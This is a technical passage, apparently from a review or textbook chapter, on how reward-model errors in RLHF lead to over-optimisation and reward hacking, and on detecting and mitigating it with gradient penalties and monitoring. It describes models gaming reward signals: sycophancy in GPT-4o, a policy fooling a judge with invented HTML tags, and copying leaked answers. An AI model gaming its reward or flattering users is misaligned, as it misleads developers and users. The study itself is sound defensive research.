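The gradient toward meeting the hard requirement is almost twice as large under all-or-nothing rewards as under partial credit if e is 90%, but only a fifth as large if e is 10%. In this model, partial credit never stops the policy from learning the hard requirement, so it can't explain the cases where the policy learned only the easy one. In those cases, learning the easy requirement probably interfered with learning the hard one, or made the responses too similar for the policy to discover how to meet it.

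### Harmless errors that turn harmful

One objection to these categories is that they classify errors by their effect on the starting policy. Training changes the policy, so it may later exploit errors that were harmless at first.

Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable responses stay harmless for a given training time, but the probability limit falls extremely fast as training time increases. Suppose each response has its own logit, errors can be as large as 2 points, and we want them to shift no probability by more than 1 percentage point. For 10 steps of size 0.1, the affected responses must have a combined starting probability below about one in 2 million. For 20 steps, the limit is about one in 50 billion. These are worst-case figures, and real errors may stay harmless for much longer, but the proof gives little reason to expect them to stay harmless throughout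 a full training run.

The problem is worse because bizarre texts can share features with ordinary responses. If the reward model favours a habit found in ordinary responses, such as extra length, every update that strengthens the habit also raises the probability of more extreme versions, including bizarre texts the policy may never have written. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, the policy that ended up writing strings of technical phrases did not write that way at first.

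The helpful errors carry a related danger, because they work by making a rare response common. Suppose the three-response policy has a fourth response, also with a probability of 1%, that is worth −1 but scored at 1 by the reward model. If the reward model scores the mediocre response correctly, the policy stalls there for a long time, which keeps it from moving towards the overrated response, and its true reward stays at about 0.8. If the reward model scores the mediocre response at −1, the policy moves equally towards the best response and the overrated one, and its average true reward ends up at about 0.

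Errors on below-average responses are safer in this respect. As the policy improves, the average reward rises and those responses fall further below it. Sampling noise, a KL penalty or similarity to high-scoring responses can weaken this effect. Developers have to keep checking the reward model on new responses from the current policy during training to catch errors on responses that were rare at first.

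## Over-optimisation: when proxy and true reward part

Reward-model errors that do no harm at the start of training can later lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises in ways that don't serve the intended goal, or that damage it. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. A policy can hack its reward without reaching this stage, for example by learning to open every answer with a harmless stock phrase that raises the proxy reward and leaves the true reward unchanged. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking more narrowly, as optimisation that lowers the true reward.

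When low reward variance slows learning, both the proxy and the true reward barely change, so a developer can recognise the problem from a flat proxy curve. Over-optimisation is harder to detect because the proxy reward rises, as it does in healthy training. To distinguish over-optimisation from healthy training, someone has to judge the responses by a standard other than the proxy.

### How the update finds an error

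Reward hacking doesn't require a policy that looks for flaws in its reward model. The ordinary update is enough, because it reinforces whatever high-scoring responses have in common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for this. Let f be 1 if a response has some feature, such as flattery, and 0 otherwise. Moving from the starting policy to the optimal policy under a KL weight of β changes the share of responses with the feature by

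Cov(f, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's responses. If the KL penalty is strong, this is approximately

p(1 − p) · gap / β

Here p is the initial share of responses that have the feature, and the gap is how much higher those responses score on average than the others. The ground-truth reward doesn't appear in either formula, so any feature that varies between responses and correlates with higher scores becomes more common, whether or not it makes the responses better. The feature doesn't have to cause the higher scores. If detailed answers score well and also tend to begin with "Great question", the phrase becomes more common along with the detail.

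A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user, flattery adds 0.2 to the score, and the responses are otherwise alike. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means people prefer the flattering version only 55% of the time. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4, which raises the share of flattering responses from 10% to 45%.

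When the penalty is weak, the average gap can also be a wrong guide to whether a feature will become more or less common. Suppose flattering responses score 0 in 99% of cases and 3 in the other 1%, while all other responses score 0.5. With β = 1, flattery becomes slightly rarer. With β = 0.25, the few scores of 3 dominate the exponential, and the odds of flattery rise about 220-fold. A test under light optimisation can therefore miss a feature that spreads under heavier optimisation.

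Shapira and colleagues applied the formula to sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments, reward models often scored agreeing with the user higher than correcting them, and this gap predicted whether optimisation made the policy more sycophantic. The factor p(1 − p) implies that a policy that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little sycophancy to amplify, at least at first.

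### Gold and proxy reward models

The standard experiment on over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements throughout many training runs would cost too much, so the team used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

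The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) and a d of 2.4. The gain in gold score follows these curves:

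best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In these formulas, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Roughly, α determines how fast the gold score rises early on, and β determines how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. This β is not the KL weight, which was zero in all the reinforcement-learning runs except those that tested its effect.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. For best-of-n,

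α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and R = α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the derivative of d · log d is log d + 1, so

α − β log d − β = 0, which gives d = exp(α/β − 1) and R = β · exp(α/β − 1)

The best-of-n curve returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The location of the reinforcement-learning peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

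Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall appears in both kinds of training, but the exact formula remains uncertain.

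### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β shrank as the reward model grew. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two policy sizes, these results are weak evidence about much larger models.

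Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score that the policy reached at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so the same divergence doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods.

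Collecting new preference data during training should postpone the decline. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula gives

R = k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The k rounds add βd · log k to the gold score. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. It can't hold for very large k, because the formula fails at small distances.

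Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the reward model scores length highly, but beyond some point extra length no longer helps. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, as in the section on reward variance, but never falls.

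The design leaves out the over-optimisation that can arise when human labels differ from what people really want, for instance when a response only looks correct. The experiment treats the gold model's labels as the truth, so it measures only how far the proxy departs from them.

### How much optimisation the data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat optimisation as choosing one response from many whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that

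gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log n) above the mean, and both limits restrict n. A budget of K nats is roughly enough to choose among exp(K) responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The smaller of exp(K) and 2pM therefore limits the gain. Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that reaches this limit up to a constant factor.

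They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies only 2.3 more nats. Developers can't use this rule to set a specific budget, because p is a simplification that nobody can measure directly.

A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. To imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, they reweighted these responses to match the optimal policy. They recorded the highest true reward reached at any strength of optimisation and compared four formulas for how it grows with M. The table shows the share of variation that each formula explained. In the noisy runs, random errors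 changed 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy size and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Best-of-n sampling gave similar results. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but log M fits almost as well as √log M. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels and couldn't distinguish the two formulas for the smallest. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. For example, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

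The theory explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. It can fall only if the proxy systematically overrates some responses. The team also tested the formula only by selecting among responses from a fixed policy, without training any policies or using human labels.

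### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits reward hacking only if a policy needs a large KL divergence to reach very high average scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this fails when the errors of the reward model have a heavy tail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

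exp(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ for every s > 0

Power laws have heavy tails and the normal distribution has a light one.

Suppose the starting policy writes a response that scores above t with probability q(t). A new policy writes such responses with probability c/t and otherwise behaves as before. They add at least t · c/t = c to its average score, however large t is. The KL divergence is approximately

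(c/t) · log((c/t) / q(t))

If the tail is heavy, log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. The table gives the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, q(t) = 1/t³, and a light tail, q(t) = exp(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
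| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy with the heavy tail writes one vastly overrated response in 100,000 and is otherwise unchanged. Its average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, while the KL penalty is negligible and its average true reward is almost unchanged. The claim about true reward assumes that true reward has a light tail, so that a few rare responses can't dominate its average. It doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true reward.

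The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, which might still improve the true reward. They think the failure is more likely when a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then raise its score by making its rare hacks more extreme, and training puts little pressure on it to preserve the quality of its other responses. Bounded rewards, discussed earlier, rule out heavy tails.

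Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence is essential. In their counterexample, the error averages zero at every level of true quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error, so selecting for very high scores selects those middling responses.

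Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse dependent errors. If the true reward g and the error e are jointly normal with mean zero, the responses whose score r exceeds a high threshold m have an average true reward of about

m · (Var(g) + Cov(g, e)) / Var(r)

This grows without limit whenever the true reward varies more than the error. If the error varies more, it can instead fall as the proxy reward rises. For example, if the true reward has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their correlation is −0.75, each additional point of proxy reward lowers the expected true reward by a quarter of a point. But the slope has the same sign at every score, so this model can't produce a rise followed by a fall. To produce the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, the relationship between score and quality has to change as scores increase.

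Heavy tails combined with dependence can be worse than Kwa and colleagues' case. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the largest errors occur on the worst responses, so selecting for high scores drives the true reward to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished useless over-optimisation from harmful over-optimisation and related the difference to the tail of the error. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, however, a lighter power-law tail makes the true reward fall faster, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine the damage.

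Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using one model based on Pythia-1.4B and another called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous, but no sensible policy would write such text. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, which is very little for a KL divergence of 13 nats.

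This is moderate evidence for light tails in those two models. A sample of 16,000 texts contains almost no information about responses rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline Gao and colleagues found probably comes from errors that depend on the true reward, and a light tail does not prevent such errors.

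### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

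Adding a new reward signal can reverse whether training encourages a feature, even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores flattering responses 0.3 lower than others and user ratings score them 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% makes flattery raise the reward by 0.02, so the policy starts to learn it. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published neither weights nor scores.

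The checks before release mostly looked good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the positive user results. Such user trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update also used as a reward. If users reward flattery, a trial based on their ratings will make a flattering model look better.

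In this case, an update that included a plausible reward signal from real users made the model worse while the usual measures improved. It's unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and newer data, and OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't publish scores over the course of training, so the case can't confirm the curves from the gold-model experiments.

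### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the reward signal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That is almost 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

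OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. Comparing outputs for the same task is the right test because it measures the difference in reward that determines whether an update reinforces a feature. OpenAI didn't publish the size of that difference, but even a small one adds up over many updates.

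A KL penalty would do little to prevent such a habit. If a word appears in one response in 10,000 and training makes it appear in one in 100, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.04 nats. This can happen even if the reward has no heavy tail, as long as the reward model has a small, consistent preference for a feature that can change without adding much KL divergence.

The habit also spread to responses that the reward did not cover. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the system prompt asked for that personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without that prompt, probably because the same parameters produce both kinds of response. Supervised fine-tuning may have strengthened the effect, because OpenAI found many examples with these words in the data for GPT-5.5. Such data can include model-written responses, and a later model then learns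 the habit by imitating them, even if the original reward is gone.

This is reward hacking in its mildest form. OpenAI found a reward that favoured the words and a plausible route by which they spread, but it didn't report the decisive test, which would have been to retrain the same model without that reward. OpenAI also gave no evidence that the true reward fell overall, so the case doesn't establish over-optimisation. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had that personality.

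## Sharp and flat optima: the gradient norm as a sign of hacking

A reward can be flat in two senses. At the start of training, it is flat if the policy's likely responses get nearly the same score, which stalls learning because the policy has almost no gradient to follow. At the end, an optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's parameters hardly lower the average score, and such an optimum may be a safer place to stop.

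Sharpness measures the second kind. If J(θ) is the average score for parameters θ, then

sharpness = the largest value of J(θ) − J(θ + u) over all changes u up to a given length

The two-response policy from the section on reward variance shows why training can start on a steep part of the reward curve and end on a flat one. Suppose the better response scores 1 point higher. When its probability is 50%, the gradient is 0.25, and reducing the logit by 1 lowers the expected score by 0.23 points. At 99.9%, the gradient is 0.001, and the same change lowers the expected score by 0.002 points. Dividing all scores by 1,000 would make the curve flat at the start too, which would slow learning without making the optimum any safer.

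### From small gradients to accurate scores

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) argues in three steps that a reward model tends to be more accurate around flat optima.

Penalising large gradients leads training to flat optima, because the average score can't change much within a region where the gradient is small throughout. The gradient at a single point is less informative, since it is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, however sharp. In practice it still gives some indication of sharpness, because noisy updates keep the policy near the top but not exactly at it. If the score falls by ½hx² at a distance x from the top, a policy 0.1 away has a gradient norm of 1 on a sharp peak with h = 10 and 0.1 on a broad one with h = 1.

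The second step of the proof shows that similar responses get similar scores at a flat optimum. It assumes that a response is a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution whose centre the parameters can move in any direction. A small change to the parameters then shifts all responses slightly. If no such shift lowers the average score much, and the slope of the proxy reward changes only gradually, the proxy reward can't be steep near the centre. Two similar responses can then have very different scores only if at least one is far from the centre.

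The third step assumes that the true reward is smooth, so it can differ by at most b between two close responses. If the proxy scores of a close pair differ by more than a, where a is larger than b, the proxy must be wrong about that pair. Compared with the true reward, its Bradley-Terry loss is higher by at least

2 · (σ(a) − σ(b))² · P(sharp pair)

where P(sharp pair) is the chance that two of the policy's responses form such a pair. With a = 3, b = 0.5 and a 10% chance, the extra loss is at least 0.02.

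This proves that sharp score differences are errors, but a reward model without them can still be inaccurate. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score has no sharp differences but is useless.

### Does the argument hold for text?

Changing the parameters makes some texts more likely and others less likely, rather than shifting the text itself slightly, and the two groups may have little in common. Applying the second step requires a measure of distance between responses, which Ackermann and colleagues concede is difficult to define for language models. They suggest using the model's hidden states, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together.

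The third step has a more basic problem, because one token can make an answer wrong. "Take 5 mg" and "Take 50 mg" look almost identical, but a good reward model should score them very differently. If distance depends on wording, the correct gap in scores counts as an error. A distance measure that puts the two answers far apart would solve this, but choosing one requires knowing which differences matter, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

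A related method shows how much depends on the interpretation of distance. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, perturb the reward model instead of the policy. They calculate how far its final layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage:

radius = |advantage| / distance of the response's features from the group's average

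The radius method gives less weight in the update to responses with a small radius. A large score difference over a small distance therefore counts as reliable under this method, but as suspicious under the flatness argument. The two methods target different failures, so both can help, but they could have opposite effects on the same response. The radius method had the highest win rate in most tests on summarisation and general instructions.

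The first step also needs care when applied to text, because softmax gradients shrink as a policy becomes confident. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) links the gradient norm to the confidence of individual tokens. In the two-response example, the gradient is 0.001 when the policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 99.9%, whether that response is excellent or a hack.

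Images fit the theory better because pixel values can change smoothly. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that people like images less where the reward is sharper, although most of its evidence comes from other models and its human study had only 17 evaluators. For text, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids distances between responses by defining flatness as how well the reward holds up across all policies within a given KL divergence, though the method is meant to make a model withstand later fine-tuning.

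### Penalising the gradient

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty of (γ/2) times the squared length of the gradient to the loss, which here is −J. Differentiating this penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues estimate them from two ordinary gradients:

1. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, g₁.
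2. The algorithm temporarily moves the parameters by ε · g₁, towards a slightly lower reward.
3. It computes a second gradient, g₂, at the new point from the same responses and scores.
4. It restores the original parameters and updates them using g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

On the sharp peak above, with ε = 0.001, g₁ is 1 and g₂ is 1.01, so the last term is γ · 10. On the broad peak it is γ · 0.1. Both corrections point towards the top, so the penalty doesn't move a policy off a sharp peak it has already reached. It favours breadth when the optimum is more like a ridge whose steepness varies, because sampling noise keeps pushing the policy off the crest and the penalty moves it along the ridge to where the sides are gentler.

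If γ equals ε, as in the team's mathematics experiments, the update uses only g₂. This is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an older method that also takes its gradient from a slightly worse point but fixes the distance to it.

The second gradient adds little time because the policy doesn't have to generate new responses. In one setup, generating responses took 7.4 seconds, while the penalty lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Reusing the responses is an approximation, since the shifted policy would generate slightly different ones. However, in a summarisation test, the best win rate with new responses was 53.0%, compared with 58.4% for reuse. The team attributes this to extra noise in the gradient. Each setting had only one run, but the result suggests that following the theory more closely doesn't necessarily work better.

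### Resetting the reference

Reference resets are an indirect way to reach flatter optima. About every 200 steps, the current policy becomes the new reference for the KL penalty, which returns the penalty to zero and lets the policy keep changing. Ackermann and colleagues keep training after the reward levels off, because the gradient norm falls substantially only then.

If every round reached its optimum, the policy after k rounds would be proportional to

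π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

Five rounds with β = 0.3 should therefore lead to the same policy as one long round with β = 0.06. When the team compared these two settings, the proxy rewards were similar at the corresponding point, but the ground-truth reward was clearly higher with resets. Gradually lowering β without moving the reference helped less.

A weaker penalty therefore can't explain the whole benefit. Flatness may explain the rest, but the team acknowledges that each reset also anchors the policy to the good responses found in the previous round, which could contribute too.

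In this formula, the effective penalty, β/k, shrinks with every round, which creates a risk. According to *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), repeatedly updating the reference without an anchor to the initial model concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring outputs and makes hacking more likely.

### Results

Ackermann and colleagues first tested whether gradient norm, sharpness and reward-model error rise and fall together. They trained Pythia-1B with resets to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. To estimate sharpness, they tried 32 random changes to the parameters and recorded the largest drop in reward. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses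 all fell.

This fits the theory, but all three could also fall because the scores of the policy's responses move closer together. The gradient then shrinks, and so does the loss on wrongly ordered pairs. Such a pair has a loss of 3.05 if its scores differ by 3 points but 0.97 if they differ by half a point. The loss can therefore fall even if ranking accuracy doesn't improve.

The effect on the final policies is stronger evidence. These are the win rates against reference summaries:

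| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The team then tested the explicit gradient penalty with Qwen2.5 models on two tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged the results. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answer supplied the main reward. The table shows how many of these problems the policy actually solved.

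| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could solve 37.5% of the GSM8K problems before training, so unregularised training destroyed almost all of this ability. The smaller policy fooled the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The gradient penalty clearly helped here, but its lead over the KL penalty is less certain. On GSM8K, the team tried only one KL weight and did not compare learning rates for the KL penalty, as it did for the gradient penalty and unregularised training.

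The penalty can help even when there are no reward errors to avoid. When a program checked the GSM8K answers, the penalty raised the larger policy's accuracy from 72.9% to 75.7%. On the hardest fifth of MATH questions, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without the penalty, and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. Ackermann and colleagues call the decline a form of reward hacking, but uneven learning seems a better description, because the reward for a correct answer was still right. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) also report a benefit with exact checkers in *Flat-RLVR*, which combines SAM with GRPO. Their policy was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts, with no loss of accuracy on a single attempt.

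In some comparisons, flatness brought no advantage. Resets didn't help Qwen2.5-1.5B on summarisation. In three repeats of the whole AlpacaFarm pipeline with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty won twice. In the third repeat, which had the most accurate reward model, resets reached 42.4% and the gradient penalty 40.2%. On summarisation with Pythia-1B, the gradient penalty's best result was 58.4%, below both GRPO results in the first table, though the runs may have differed in length.

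### Flat but wrong

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method may favour optima that are flat but wrong. If the proxy reward has such optima, penalising the gradient could even cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They didn't see this in their experiments and know of no reward that behaves this way.

Reward hacking could also happen at a flat optimum. For example, if a reward model adds the same bonus to any answer that opens with praise, small changes to the rest of the answer don't affect the bonus. The error therefore produces no sharp score differences among those answers.

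An outside test suggests this may be a practical problem. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts leaked the answer. The true reward is the policy's score without the leak.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
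|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

Both methods delayed the hacking, but neither prevented it. Copying a leaked answer works on every prompt and with almost any wording, so it could well be a broad optimum, although Deng and colleagues didn't measure its sharpness. Their paper is a preliminary workshop study that promotes a competing method, and it doesn't report the strength of the gradient penalty, so a stronger penalty might have delayed the hacking longer. Their own method only allows updates in directions learned from a short period of supervised training on clean examples. It kept the true reward above 0.5 for both epochs, but it requires those examples.

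Training can remove an error that is rewarded on one problem but keep an error that is rewarded on many. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this in a toy experiment, which trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, these made up about 13% of the accepted answers. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because training on the other problems penalised that answer and all problems shared the same parameters. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% ± 5 points, and at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 points. The paper didn't measure flatness, but its result suggests looking for errors that recur across many prompts.

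### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the GSM8K runs with a model as judge, the gradient norm rose as hacking began and true accuracy fell. Developers can monitor it at almost no cost, since training computes the gradient anyway. But the same reading can have several causes:

| Proxy reward | Gradient norm | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Small | The scores don't separate the policy's responses |
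| Rising | Large | Normal fast learning, or the start of hacking |
| High | Rising | Hacking, or numerical instability |
| High | Small | A good broad optimum, or a flat but wrong one |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends tracking the standard deviation of the rewards, which approaches zero when the gradient is about to disappear. It also lists spikes in the gradient norm among the signs that appear 30 to 100 steps before a run visibly fails. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found an earlier warning of training collapse in a growing mismatch between the token probabilities computed during training and during generation, which was visible while the gradient norm still looked normal. No threshold for the gradient norm applies to every run, because the norm depends on the scale of the scores.

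The direction of the gradient may be more informative than its length. Deng and colleagues compared the main direction of the parameter changes at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and was about 0.2 lower in a run with hacking.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradient's direction to find individual hacked responses. The method computes the gradient that would make a response more likely, compresses it and scales it to a length of 1, which removes the gradient norm. It then sorts the responses into two clusters, and a language model inspects 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the hacks. On a set of logic questions, the method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80%. A method that cuts the reasoning short to see how early the model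 can give the answer scored about 60%, and a language model that read the reasoning scored about 40%. On mathematics, the gradient method detected hacking before it became dominant, but it worked less well once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

Hidden states can provide a similar signal. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) finds a direction in them along which hacked responses score higher. It then reduces the advantages of responses that score above average along this direction.

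A simpler check compares progress in training with progress on a held-out objective. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) tracks the ratio of the held-out rate of progress to the training rate, which stays near 1 in a healthy run and falls towards 0 when the policy exploits features of the training signal that don't transfer. Ordinary overfitting also lowers this ratio. If the same flawed reward model scores both sets of responses, both rewards can rise while the answers get worse, so the held-out objective must come from a different source.

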